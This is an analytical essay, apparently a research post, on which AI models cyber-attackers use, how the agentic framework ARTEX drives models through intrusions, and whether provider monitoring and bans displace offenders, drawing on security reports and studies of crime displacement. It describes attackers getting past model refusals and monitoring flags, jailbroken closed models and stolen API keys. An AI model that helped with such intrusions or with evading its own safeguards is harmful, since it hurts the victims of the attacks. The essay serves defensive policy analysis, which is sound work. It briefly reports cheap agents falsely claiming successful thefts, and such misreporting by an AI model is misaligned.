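The formula assumes that attackers get nothing from the closed model during the lag. If monitoring stops only 40% of their attempts, as in the fraud example, a four-month lag at the 10% patching rate is worth $13.8 million instead of $34.4 million. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities are the same ones* reports that a criminal used a frontier model to find a way around two-factor authentication and exploited it before any defender knew of the flaw. Google confirmed the case in May 2026. A long lag would not have helped the victims, because the attacker didn't need to wait for an open-weight model.

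Other attackers may take longer than the lag suggests. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed in early October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model, more than a month after its weights came out. This is weak evidence, since a victim often can't tell which model an attacker used. But criminals do need time to adopt new tools, and defenders can use that time too.

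A delay helps least against attackers who lose little by waiting. A four-month delay costs a ransomware gang four months of income, but someone planning a single devastating attack can carry it out four months later. A is then zero, and the delay helps only if defences have improved in the meantime. In the earlier example, monitoring was worth $16 million a year because of two attackers of this kind. It is worth nothing against them if both can wait until an open-weight model catches up and nobody has prepared.

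Preparing within a few months is especially hard in biology. Toner suggests measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, but much of this would take years. Having the stronger model may not help defenders enough either. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Forecasting may help more than a slightly longer lag, since a reliable warning one year before the first dangerous model would give defenders sixteen months to prepare instead of four.

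## Which models do attackers use?

Many attackers seem content with a weaker model, and a lag between closed and open-weight models does little to protect their victims. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from 13 November, covers an agentic attack framework, software that lets a language model plan and carry out a computer intrusion. ARTEX has no model of its own, so its user connects it to one or more models and describes a goal in ordinary language. AI agents then work towards that goal with little further help.

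ARTEX works with Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi, among others, so users can easily switch models, and their choices are good evidence of what they prefer. The FBI reports that Chinese models were the most common on installations that attackers controlled, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. It attributes this to their mix of capability and low cost, and to a "lack of observable guardrails" when the attacker presents the job as a penetration test, which is an attack that a system's owner authorises to find its weak points.

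These models were good enough to do real damage. According to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), attackers using ARTEX took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Others broke into a cloud backup service and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts. ARTEX's developer, who says the tool was meant for authorised testing, withdrew it on 8 October, but free copies and a paid edition still circulate.

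### What does the FBI's finding rest on?

Most of the case detail in the alert comes from security companies. In the passage on models, the FBI cites two sources and gives no sample size or percentages. One is probably the security company Check Point, because the FBI also cites that source for agents that used exposed cloud keys to tamper with the distribution of iPhone apps, and Check Point's researchers had described such an incident the week before. The other source also covers the South Korean attacks, for which YAC News lists the security companies CrowdStrike and Zscaler and the EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU.

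Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identifies 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and open to the internet at the time. The evidence on models comes from only ten servers, whose administrators had accidentally left their whole ARTEX database open, according to Antipov's (2026) *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ*, a Russian news report on the research. The researchers could read the operators' conversations with their agents, the attack history and the details of the models. DeepSeek Flash came up most often, but Antipov gives no percentages either.

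Ten databases are a small sample. If, for example, seven of the ten operators mainly used DeepSeek Flash, the true share among all operators could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, even if the ten were a random sample. The result also depends on whether the researchers counted operators or tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One operator's agents used 36 billion tokens, while another's used 167.5 million. In a count of tokens, the first operator would count as much as 215 operators like the second, so a single heavy user could make almost any model look dominant.

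The ten are all operators who forgot to lock their database, so they are not a random sample. People who hide their consoles well may also choose their models differently, for instance by running one locally. Carelessness seems fairly common among ARTEX users in general. YAC News describes a ready-made ARTEX package with a backdoor that let outsiders control the user's computer. People downloaded it about 9,000 times, and 62 internet-facing installations were running it in early November.

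The larger counts of exposed consoles are weak evidence of attackers' preferences. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, a post from the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 1,465 hosts with exposed copies of the tool. Some could belong to researchers or to companies testing their own systems. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed copies were in use alongside other malicious tools, but this doesn't show who was running the rest.

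### Did the models run locally?

Nobody has shown where most of these models ran. DeepSeek Flash, for example, is open-weight and can run locally or on a hosted service, so knowing that an attacker used it isn't enough to tell where it ran.

Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, treats the ARTEX attacks as a sign that providers are losing control, because they have no account to suspend when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machines. That is true of local models, but Vehent gives no evidence that the ARTEX operators ran models locally. In the note Vehent cites, the Cloud Security Alliance says only that they could have.

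Some signs suggest that at least part of the activity went through hosted models. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports on an Amazon investigation into Chinese-linked groups that used ARTEX to steal access credentials for AI models on a large scale. The groups then used the stolen keys to run AI models in their search for more credentials. Such keys work only on somebody else's servers, so the groups didn't need to buy hardware or pay for access.

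The number of tokens also makes a home computer unlikely in at least one case. The operator used 36 billion in about two weeks, or almost 30,000 a second. Much of that was probably repeated text, because agents typically reread their earlier work at every step, and a computer can store some of the results instead of recomputing them. A rented server might have handled the load, but paying a host by the token would have been simpler, and Antipov puts the cost at only $700 to $1,500.

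Google has seen attackers both run open-weight models locally and use them through a hosting service. Vehent cites Google's finding that a China-linked group ran local models inside cloud systems it had already broken into, so the victim supplied the computing power. In June 2025, Google found that malware from APT28, a Russian state hacking group, was sending requests to a Qwen model through Hugging Face and using the answers as commands. Hugging Face could have cut off that access.

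If the ARTEX operators used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have logged their requests and banned them too. An operator's console shows whether a model refused a task, but it wouldn't show whether the host kept records or passed them to the police. "Lack of observable guardrails" therefore means that the model didn't refuse the attackers' tasks, but the host may still have been able to see them. The databases that Check Point's researchers read may well show whether the operators used DeepSeek's service, because ARTEX needs an address to send its requests to.

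### Attackers with more than one model

In the best-documented operations, the attackers used several models.

| Operation | Models | How investigators know | Local or hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on South Korean financial institutions | Mainly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | Files from the attackers' own servers, and Korean press reports | Unknown |
| Vapor Panda's espionage campaign | Mainly DeepSeek, also another commercial model | Transcripts from an exposed controller | Unknown |
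| One operator in Check Point's research | Claude Opus 5.5, then Chinese models | An exposed database | Opus hosted, the others unknown |

In the South Korean case, the attackers had GLM-5.3, which CAISI rated the best open-weight model for hacking, but they used it only in a supporting role. So attackers can have an unmonitored model that is more capable than the one they mostly use.

These attackers may not have needed a better model. According to Vehent, they found services that returned sensitive data to anyone who supplied a valid customer identifier, then tried one identifier after another. Security testers have been reporting this kind of flaw for 20 years. The FBI's list of techniques from other ARTEX attacks includes exploiting similarly familiar weaknesses, such as poor administrator passwords.

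CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that an espionage group it links to China used DeepSeek and another commercial model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) adds that the group targeted more than 200 organisations. The group broke deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and probably compromised a third. CrowdStrike learned this because the attackers' controller intermittently exposed their tools, target lists and agent transcripts. According to Bot Mutiny, no government or victim has publicly confirmed the findings.

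Nobody has named the second model. Trent writes in *ARTEX at Scale* (2026) that DeepSeek was the main one and that the agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens just for planning in a single intrusion. If the second model was closed, its provider may have records of part of the campaign. The group might also have split the work so that a closed model received only the innocent-looking parts, as in the earlier example of a fraudster who combines two models. But attackers also use several models for more ordinary reasons, such as having a backup when one is slow.

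One operator in Check Point's research switched to Chinese models after Opus 5.5 refused. Opus 5.5 was the only model on which the researchers saw guardrails. This is direct evidence that a closed model's safeguards can drive a user away, but it comes from one person.

### What do victims' reports add?

Britain's NCSC based its 24 November post, *Familiar weaknesses exploited faster*, on incidents reported by victim organisations in several sectors. According to Martin, the NCSC named ARTEX as the framework getting the most attention, along with Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. The NCSC said attacks were getting cheaper largely because such frameworks are widely available and work with either cheap open models or illegally resold API access.

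The NCSC didn't estimate how many attackers take each route. Its observation includes resellers, and people who buy stolen or resold access often do so to reach a closed model. The observation is therefore consistent with attackers using whatever is cheap, including closed models when someone else is paying, and doesn't show that they have abandoned closed models.

Victims can't easily tell which model an attacker used. They see the requests that reach their systems, and a request written by DeepSeek looks much like one written by Claude. Vehent notes that the requests Microsoft observed carried the labels of ordinary programming tools such as curl. Investigators usually need the attacker's server, malware that contains the model's address, or a provider's logs to identify the model.

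Victims' reports also over-represent attacks that are easy to notice. The NCSC says agentic frameworks are noisy, because they try everything, and that defenders can detect them easily for now. An attacker who asks a chatbot for a script and runs it by hand would probably never appear in these reports as AI-assisted.

### What do ordinary criminals use?

Most criminals don't run espionage campaigns, and the evidence on which models they use is mixed. The security company ReliaQuest (2026) studied criminal forums and reported in June that preferences had shifted towards uncensored open-weight models. It named Alibaba's Qwen, the French company Mistral's models, and Dolphin, a family of open-weight models fine-tuned to refuse less. Forum members routinely complained about the guardrails on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, and one called GPT models "unusable for a long time now".

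The members considered the open-weight models less capable but more predictable. Another member wrote, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 in mind, that "even the smartest model will be useless" to someone who can't get around its restrictions. They also liked being able to run open-weight models locally for privacy, and not having to rely on a company to keep a session going.

A month later, Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, took the opposite view in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*. He said hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open-source models require a lot of technical expertise and computing power. Like ReliaQuest, Walton was familiar with what hackers say on forums, where they compare models and trade tricks for getting past safeguards.

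The two claims are compatible, because ReliaQuest described a shift, and a model can gain many users without becoming the most popular. The complaints about Claude and ChatGPT also suggest that many forum members were still trying to use them. Axios also reports that underground markets sell jailbroken versions of the leading closed models, which would have few buyers if criminals had given up on those models.

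Neither claim comes with numbers. ReliaQuest doesn't state in its announcement how many forums or posts its researchers read, and Axios doesn't report what Walton's comparison is based on. Forums are also an imperfect guide to what attackers do, because they only show what people choose to write about. People have more reason to complain about a recent account ban than to reveal a method that works. Sellers also promote their own products there.

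Walton's view may also be out of date. ARTEX came out at the end of July and GLM-5.3 in August, so criminals who want to carry out an attack with an open-weight model now have better tools than when Walton spoke. Walton's reason also applies mainly to local models, because a criminal who buys access to a hosted DeepSeek model needs no special hardware and little more skill than a ChatGPT user.

Individual cases rarely show which models attackers use. Axios describes a largely automated ransomware attack, a cloud intrusion that took 72 hours instead of weeks, and a bank fraud in Mexico, but doesn't name the model behind any of them. Arete's *Threat actor leverages AI to breach FortiGate devices* attributes an attack on firewalls to someone who used commercial AI tools to write scripts and attack plans quickly. This somewhat supports Walton, although "commercial" covers many products.

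### Why each observer sees a different favourite

Each AI company sees only its own customers. Anthropic can learn from the 832 accounts it banned how criminals use Claude, but not how many criminals use other models. Vehent lists cases in which AI companies caught attackers, including more than 40 malicious networks that OpenAI had disrupted by October 2025. These cases show that attackers have often used closed models, but a decline in them could mean that attackers had left, that they had got better at hiding, or that the provider was looking less carefully.

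Suppose 1,000 criminals use AI. Nine hundred ask a closed chatbot for scripts and phishing letters. The other hundred run agentic frameworks, and 80 of those use DeepSeek. Researchers who search for exposed consoles would see only the framework users, and would find that 80% of them use DeepSeek. Walton would still be right that closed models are more popular, since nine in ten criminals use them. OpenAI and Anthropic would have plenty of accounts to ban, but they might not notice the framework users if all hundred were on DeepSeek.

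These numbers are invented, but the real figures could easily produce the same disagreement. A group's share of users can also differ from its share of harm. If each of the hundred framework users did 50 times as much harm as a chatbot user, framework users would account for about 85% of the total harm, and DeepSeek's users alone for about 68%.

Fully local use is the hardest to count because it leaves no account at an AI company, no payment and no stolen key. An exposed console or a police seizure can reveal it, but someone who runs both the model and the attack tools behind a firewall may leave no trace of the model. All the other kinds of evidence therefore probably underestimate local use, though nobody knows by how much.

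Commercial interests also affect the evidence. ReliaQuest, Check Point, CrowdStrike and Expel all sell protection and benefit when customers fear AI-assisted attacks, which is a good reason to distrust their claims about how dangerous these attacks are. Their claims about which model an attacker used are less suspect, because they can sell protection whether the attacker used DeepSeek or Claude.

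### Reliability, skill and nationality

Attackers may prefer DeepSeek Flash for its consistency rather than as a reaction to monitoring. ReliaQuest's forum members valued a model that works the same way every time, which can matter more than intelligence in a long attack. In the earlier example of a 60-operation attack, the best model succeeds 22% of the time. If it also refuses 5% of operations and the attacker can't get past a refusal, its success rate falls to 1%. A weaker model with twice as many errors and no refusals succeeds about 5% of the time.

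Reliability is hard to separate from monitoring, since a provider that bans an account in the middle of an attack also makes its model less reliable for the attacker. But many refusals come from the model's training rather than from monitoring, so an attacker may prefer DeepSeek because it refuses less, and not care whether DeepSeek keeps logs. A host that monitored quietly could still catch that attacker.

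Running a large model locally takes expertise, as Walton pointed out, so beginners should be more likely to use hosted services. Attacking someone with ARTEX takes much less skill. The FBI warns that people with minimal expertise can use it for complex attacks, and in most of the operations that Check Point's researchers observed, the operator set a task and then mainly asked for progress updates.

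That was often not enough to make money. The agents that used 36 billion tokens attacked ten services that sell certificates for signing iPhone apps. They stole more than 300 certificates, but only three worked. Another operator gave agents 292 targets and told them to move cryptocurrency to a wallet, which was still empty four days later. Antipov writes that some models reported a successful theft because a server had returned a positive reply. A stronger model might have checked the balance, so using a cheap one may have hurt these attackers without their knowing it.

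The popularity of Chinese models may also reflect who uses ARTEX. Its developer is Chinese, and several of the known attackers have links to China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China but DeepSeek does, so a Chinese operator might choose it for the same reasons as any other Chinese programmer. The ARTEX findings therefore can't show what criminals elsewhere prefer, although the models favoured by ReliaQuest's forum members also included a Chinese one, Qwen.

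### When the cheap model wins anyway

Price could explain much of the rest. The certificate thief's agents cost about 2 to 4 cents per million tokens. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4-Pro. At that ratio, the same campaign, which produced three working certificates, would have cost roughly $31,000 to $67,000. The ratio is a rough guide, since a stronger model may need fewer attempts and the thief used Flash, not V4-Pro.

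Low costs make it worthwhile to attack people who have little worth stealing. In another campaign, agents attacked 13 sites that trade in hacked game accounts and found over 190,000 logins for the game *Honor of Kings*. About 3.3% of the logins tested in a spot check still worked, which suggests roughly 6,000 working accounts in total. The five-day operation cost $180 to $360, or 3 to 6 cents per working account.

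For attacks like these, monitoring may not affect the choice of model. Suppose a closed model succeeds 30% of the time and costs $12.50 per attempt, while an open-weight one succeeds 25% of the time and costs $0.28. If a success is worth $100, the closed model earns an average profit of $17.50 per attempt and the open-weight one $24.72. The attacker would choose the open-weight model even if nobody monitored the closed one. The closed model is more profitable only when a success is worth more than about $244.

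This changes the value of monitoring in the choice model, which was based on the assumption that the fraudster would use the hosted model if it were unmonitored. Monitoring doesn't displace an attacker who prefers the cheap model anyway, so the closed model's provider can't take credit for that attacker's lower success rate. Monitoring affects attackers who would find the better model worth its price, or who use a stolen key and pay nothing.

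Price is a less convincing explanation for Vapor Panda's choice of model. A group that breaks into foreign ministries could presumably afford a better model for its most important targets, yet it used DeepSeek for most of the work. Perhaps the group wanted to avoid American companies that might recognise the victims and warn them, or perhaps DeepSeek was good enough. The transcripts show what the group's agents did, but they may not show how it chose a model if it did so before the campaign.

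## Where do offenders go when enforcement tightens?

Vapor Panda used DeepSeek, but that doesn't mean the monitoring of American models drove the group there. To show that a ban or new safeguard displaces offenders, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after it and compare them with similar people it didn't affect.

Comparing banned offenders with similar ones who kept their accounts matters because offenders also change models for other reasons. Suppose a provider bans 100 fraudsters, and three months later 60 of them use an open-weight model. If 45 of 100 similar fraudsters who kept their accounts have also switched, because the open-weight model got cheaper, the ban explains only 15 of the 60 switches.

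A provider is unlikely to leave known criminals alone for an experiment, but it could introduce a safeguard in one country a few weeks before another, or compare accounts that scored just above its ban threshold with accounts just below. It would still need help from other AI companies, banks or security firms to learn what the banned users did elsewhere.

### What happened after AI companies stepped in?

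There seems to be no published study of this kind for AI services. The public evidence is a few cases without comparison groups, most of them chosen by the AI companies. The forum complaints about safeguards that ReliaQuest read suggest a motive for leaving, but they don't show how many people left for that reason.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead with five of the six themes in the original plan.

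ChatGPT's refusal to help plan the campaign didn't prevent it. OpenAI doesn't know whether the planners turned to another model or wrote the plan themselves. The user's reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models running locally, but the wider programme may have been using those anyway. Among the posts OpenAI could find, each video had fewer than ten views and the most popular meme had 108. ChatGPT's help might not have increased their reach, since OpenAI thinks the popularity of the posting accounts mattered more than AI-generated content in the operations it studied. The company learned of the launch only because the user came back to ChatGPT. If it had banned the account after the first request, it might have missed the campaign.

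Banned users also return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes new accounts belonging to "Stop News", a Russian propaganda operation that the company had disrupted a year earlier. The operators now made far fewer images with ChatGPT and used it to write scripts for videos, which they produced with other companies' AI tools. The French agency VIGINUM noticed that the operation's use of AI images fell drastically after OpenAI and Meta published reports on it. The timing suggests that exposure changed the group's behaviour, but AI video tools improved a great deal that year, and the group might have adopted them without a ban.

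Another propaganda group used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI disrupted its operation, which OpenAI called "A2Z", in 2024, and Anthropic exposed an operation by the same group in early 2025. The group may have moved to Claude because OpenAI banned it, or it may have been using both companies' models all along. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail, so other moves of this kind probably go unnoticed.

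Some users also look at alternatives before they are banned. OpenAI found that people using a group of Chinese-language ChatGPT accounts for phishing and malware were already researching what they could automate with DeepSeek. If those people later used DeepSeek, researchers without a comparison group would wrongly attribute the move to the ban.

Many attackers go to some trouble to keep using closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes propagandists who reached Claude through foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and services that hid their location. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, using a tool that switched between them. A Russian-speaking gang attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to get it failed.

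The gang and the hacktivist could have downloaded an open-weight model for free, so they presumably saw some advantage in Claude. The gang probably wanted its capability. The hacktivist's reason is less clear, because a stolen key also provides free computing and cover. Anthropic's case studies don't measure how many banned users leave for good. Even if nine in ten switched permanently to DeepSeek, the case studies would cover only the one in ten who came back.

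### Most street crime doesn't simply move

Criminologists have much better data on displacement, and they have usually found less of it than people expect. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier to commit. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that 26% of the 572 checks for displacement in these evaluations found some. In 27% of the checks, crime also decreased outside the measure's target, for example in neighbouring streets, an effect called diffusion of benefits.

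The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the crimes moved. In 13 studies, the reviewers could compare the crime prevented with the crime that moved to nearby areas, and on average the measures prevented more than they moved. The review has less evidence on changes of method, the closest equivalent to changing AI models. Only 49 checks covered these, and 11 found them.

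Researchers can also miss displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that offenders may move to places researchers have no data on, or to offences that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. A user who moves from ChatGPT to a local model is just as hard to track, so a similar review of bans from AI services could easily find little displacement when there was a lot.

The guide attributes the low figures to the many offenders who respond to an easy opportunity and won't work hard to replace it. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security. When police and street closures disrupted a street prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up the trade, which they had entered because it was an easy way to make money. Career criminals are more likely to carry on, but even they prefer places and methods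 they know, and need time to learn new ones.

This reasoning should also apply, though less strongly, to many people who misuse AI casually. The shoplifter has to take a bus to reach an alternative, but someone ChatGPT refuses can paste the same request into another app within a minute, and has little to learn because the apps work in much the same way. Moving to a large local model takes more effort and would put off more people.

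Diffusion of benefits could work in the provider's favour. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, attribute it partly to offenders' uncertainty about how far the extra risk extends, and partly to their exaggerated sense of how poor the rewards have become. Someone banned from Claude might assume that every other AI company watches its users as closely, and so avoid even hosts that don't. They would have little reason to fear being watched while using a model on their own computer.

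### Metal detectors and determined attackers

Terrorists seem to have adapted much more fully. When American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply over the next three years. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to check whether other attacks had risen. In a model like theirs, the number of attacks of each type depends on recent numbers of every type, so one type can replace another. They tested whether the numbers shifted when a policy began, and found strong evidence that terrorists substitute some types of attack for others. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one.

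A later meta-analysis of five airport security studies found about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds, according to CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates crime-prevention practices. The change in total attacks was not statistically significant, although the policy would have looked very successful to anyone who counted only hijackings.

The five studies provide less evidence than their number suggests, because four of them used data from between 1968 and 1988 and so probably counted many of the same attacks. Public Safety Canada summarises a systematic review that found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. Counting attacks also gives a kidnapping the same weight as the hijacking of a full airliner, so the harm may have fallen even if the number of attacks didn't.

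The analogy fits AI users who have a fixed goal and several ways to reach it, such as an intelligence service. Displacement may be easier for them than it was for the terrorists, because a hacker who loses access to Claude can keep the same target and plan and look for another model, while a group that gave up hijacking had to plan a different kind of crime.

### Closing services that sell attacks

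The closest analogy is probably the market for booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it drops offline. Customers pay perhaps $10 to $20 a month. They need almost no skill, much like people who use AI to do hacking they couldn't do alone.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured how attacks changed after police and courts acted. Its main data came from honeypots, decoy computers that attackers try to use to amplify their traffic. It modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and the time of year, and estimated how far attacks fell below the expected level after each event. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used similar methods to study a larger operation that began in December 2022, with four sources of attack data and information on who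 visited the seized sites.

| Event | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the case of the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
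| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

Most of these effects are large but soon disappear. A 32% fall lasting ten weeks amounts to about 6% of a year's attacks. The figure for December 2022 may also be too high, because attacks often dip around Christmas anyway.

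Displacement explains part of the recovery. In 2018, the FBI closed two of the three largest booters, and the third held about 60% of the market once the market recovered. After the 2022 seizures, 25 of the 48 booters came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. They got 80 to 90% fewer visits, but the number of attacks still recovered. Vu and colleagues suggest customers had moved to new booters or other methods. An AI company that sees few banned users return could likewise be losing their traffic without reducing the harm they do.

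The booter studies also compare a country where authorities intervened with one where they did not, a comparison that is missing for AI. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts, shown only in the UK, that told people searching for booters that such attacks are illegal. On the researchers' measure, growth in attacks on British targets fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while growth in attacks on American targets rose from 5.3 to 6.8. The two countries had previously followed similar patterns, so the adverts probably caused the difference, assuming that most attackers choose targets in their own country.

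The adverts, which cost a few thousand pounds, worked by deterrence. They didn't close any booters, so anyone who still wanted to attack could have done so. According to Vu and colleagues, the effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped. Booter customers may be unusually easy to deter. Police believe that many are minors, and many customers wrongly think that using a booter is legal. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy that would hide the visitor's address.

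### What keeps displaced customers away?

Even a small obstacle, such as a tedious payment method, seems to drive away many of a service's customers. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the other 89% may have moved to a booter that still accepted PayPal rather than giving up.

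Customers also have to know where else to go. About three-quarters of the visitors to the seized booters tried only one of the sites. Some may have gone straight to a booter that was still running, but the researchers couldn't see that. Popular open-weight models are easy to find because their developers advertise them and they appear in search results.

Police can also make the alternatives look dangerous. Before the 2022 seizures, the National Crime Agency set up fake booters, let people register and then showed them a warning. Members of Hack Forums, which had closed its booter section, later told each other to stay away from such sites. In an earlier case, police closed the darknet market AlphaBay, and users moved to its competitor Hansa. Dutch police were secretly monitoring Hansa's server, so for a time displacement let them see more. This single episode is weak evidence of how darknet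 users usually respond to closures.

Professional criminals lose time even when they find a replacement. Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against malware services, disrupted the Bumblebee malware in May 2024, and it was back by October. Two others, SystemBC and DanaBot, returned within three and six months respectively. Uren also cites the security company Proofpoint on Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords and other data. It gained customers as police took down its competitors, until police took it down too in November 2025. Its customers then had to rebuild their attacks around something else, and some malware sellers became more selective about their buyers. Proofpoint's observations don't include an estimate of how many attacks this disruption prevented.

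### How far do these cases carry over to AI?

Casual misusers of AI probably resemble booter customers, and a ban or a warning may stop many of them. Professional criminals are more like Rhadamanthys's customers, who needed time to retool but had a strong reason to do so. However, none of the studies provides a displacement rate that applies to AI, because the effects of enforcement and the quality of the substitutes differ in important ways.

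Seizing a booter cuts off all its customers at once, whereas banning an AI account cuts off only one. The booter's operator also has to rebuild a website and win back customers before the attacks can resume, while a banned AI user can still download an open-weight model.

Distrust should also deter fewer people from using local models, since the police can run a fake booter but can't monitor a model on someone's own computer. It may deter more people from using resellers. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. A banned user who turns to such a reseller may unknowingly get a weaker model than they paid for.

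A poor fit between the substitute and the task could be the strongest obstacle to switching, but it is the least permanent. A shoplifter who gives up because the next supermarket is too far away has no new reason to start again next year, since the distance stays the same. Open-weight models, however, improve every few months. Suppose a provider bans 100 fraudsters in January. Thirty switch to an open-weight model immediately, and 70 give up because no available substitute is good enough for their scam. A study in March would put displacement at 30%. In June, somebody releases an open-weight model as good as the one they lost. If half of the 70 notice and start again, displacement rises to 65%, even though the provider has changed nothing.

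The other half may have found honest work by then, or lost interest. A delay can therefore prevent some harm permanently, but nobody has measured how many banned AI users stay away until the substitute catches up.

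## What does monitoring catch, and whom does it hinder?

A provider can ban only the people it notices. The worked example assumed that monitoring stops 40% of fraud attempts, but no AI company seems to have published a real figure. The companies' studies describe the users they caught, and most of what outsiders know about the users they missed comes from chat logs that careless attackers left behind.

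### What do 832 banned accounts show?

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each user did and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of intruders' techniques, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

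Most of these users were preparing attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malware, and 65% used it to disguise code or files. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and evasiveness, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or possible damage. They added the points instead of multiplying them so that someone who had written working malware but not yet used it would still score highly. The score therefore ranks cases by how worrying they are and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

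Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), so the most worrying users were not necessarily experts. This is mildly encouraging for the provider, because less skilled users should find it harder to replace Claude with a good local model.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but concede that better detection may have contributed. The score relies partly on Anthropic's classifiers, so if they got better at detecting what users were doing, scores could have risen without any change in users' behavior.

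None of this gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many accounts Anthropic missed. The 832 accounts would be 80% of the total if 208 similar ones escaped, but 8% if 9,568 did. They are also only some of the accounts Anthropic caught, since Guru and colleagues picked those with enough detail to classify. One person can also use many accounts, and Anthropic found a propagandist in Bangladesh who rotated through 29.

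A provider could roughly estimate its detection rate from cases that outsiders report. If outsiders report 50 misused accounts and the provider has already banned 20 of them, its detection rate is about 40%, assuming the outsiders' cases are typical. Anthropic's September 2026 report contains a little evidence of this kind. Of the nine influence operations it describes, Anthropic found seven through its own work and two through tips, one from OpenAI and one from investigators who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Nine cases that Anthropic chose because they were notable can't support an estimate, but its own systems had apparently missed at least two large users.

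### A thousand sessions and ten flags

Safeguards rarely flagged the low-skilled hacker in Uren's example, who broke into at least 14 companies. The hacker had copied two AI agents onto somebody else's server. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the hacker's files and passed them to the security researchers at OALABS. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the files contained more than 1,000 sessions, in which OpenAI's Codex, running a version of GPT-5.2, flagged one policy violation and Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, flagged nine. The hacker did almost all of the hacking with Claude, so its higher count doesn't mean that it was stricter.

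The flags also came late. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), most appeared when the hacker asked how to make money from stolen data, and the hacker got past most of the flags. The logs don't show whether the hacker made any money.

The detection probability d in the choice model applies to a whole attempt, so it differs from the flag rate per session, which was about 1% (ten flags in 1,000 sessions). If the hacker spread the 1,000 sessions evenly over 14 companies, each company took about 71. With a 1% chance of a flag in each session, there would be a 51% chance of at least one flag per company. A provider that suspended accounts after a single flag might have stopped about half of the attempts. In this case, the hacker usually lost only one request when flagged, so d was close to zero.

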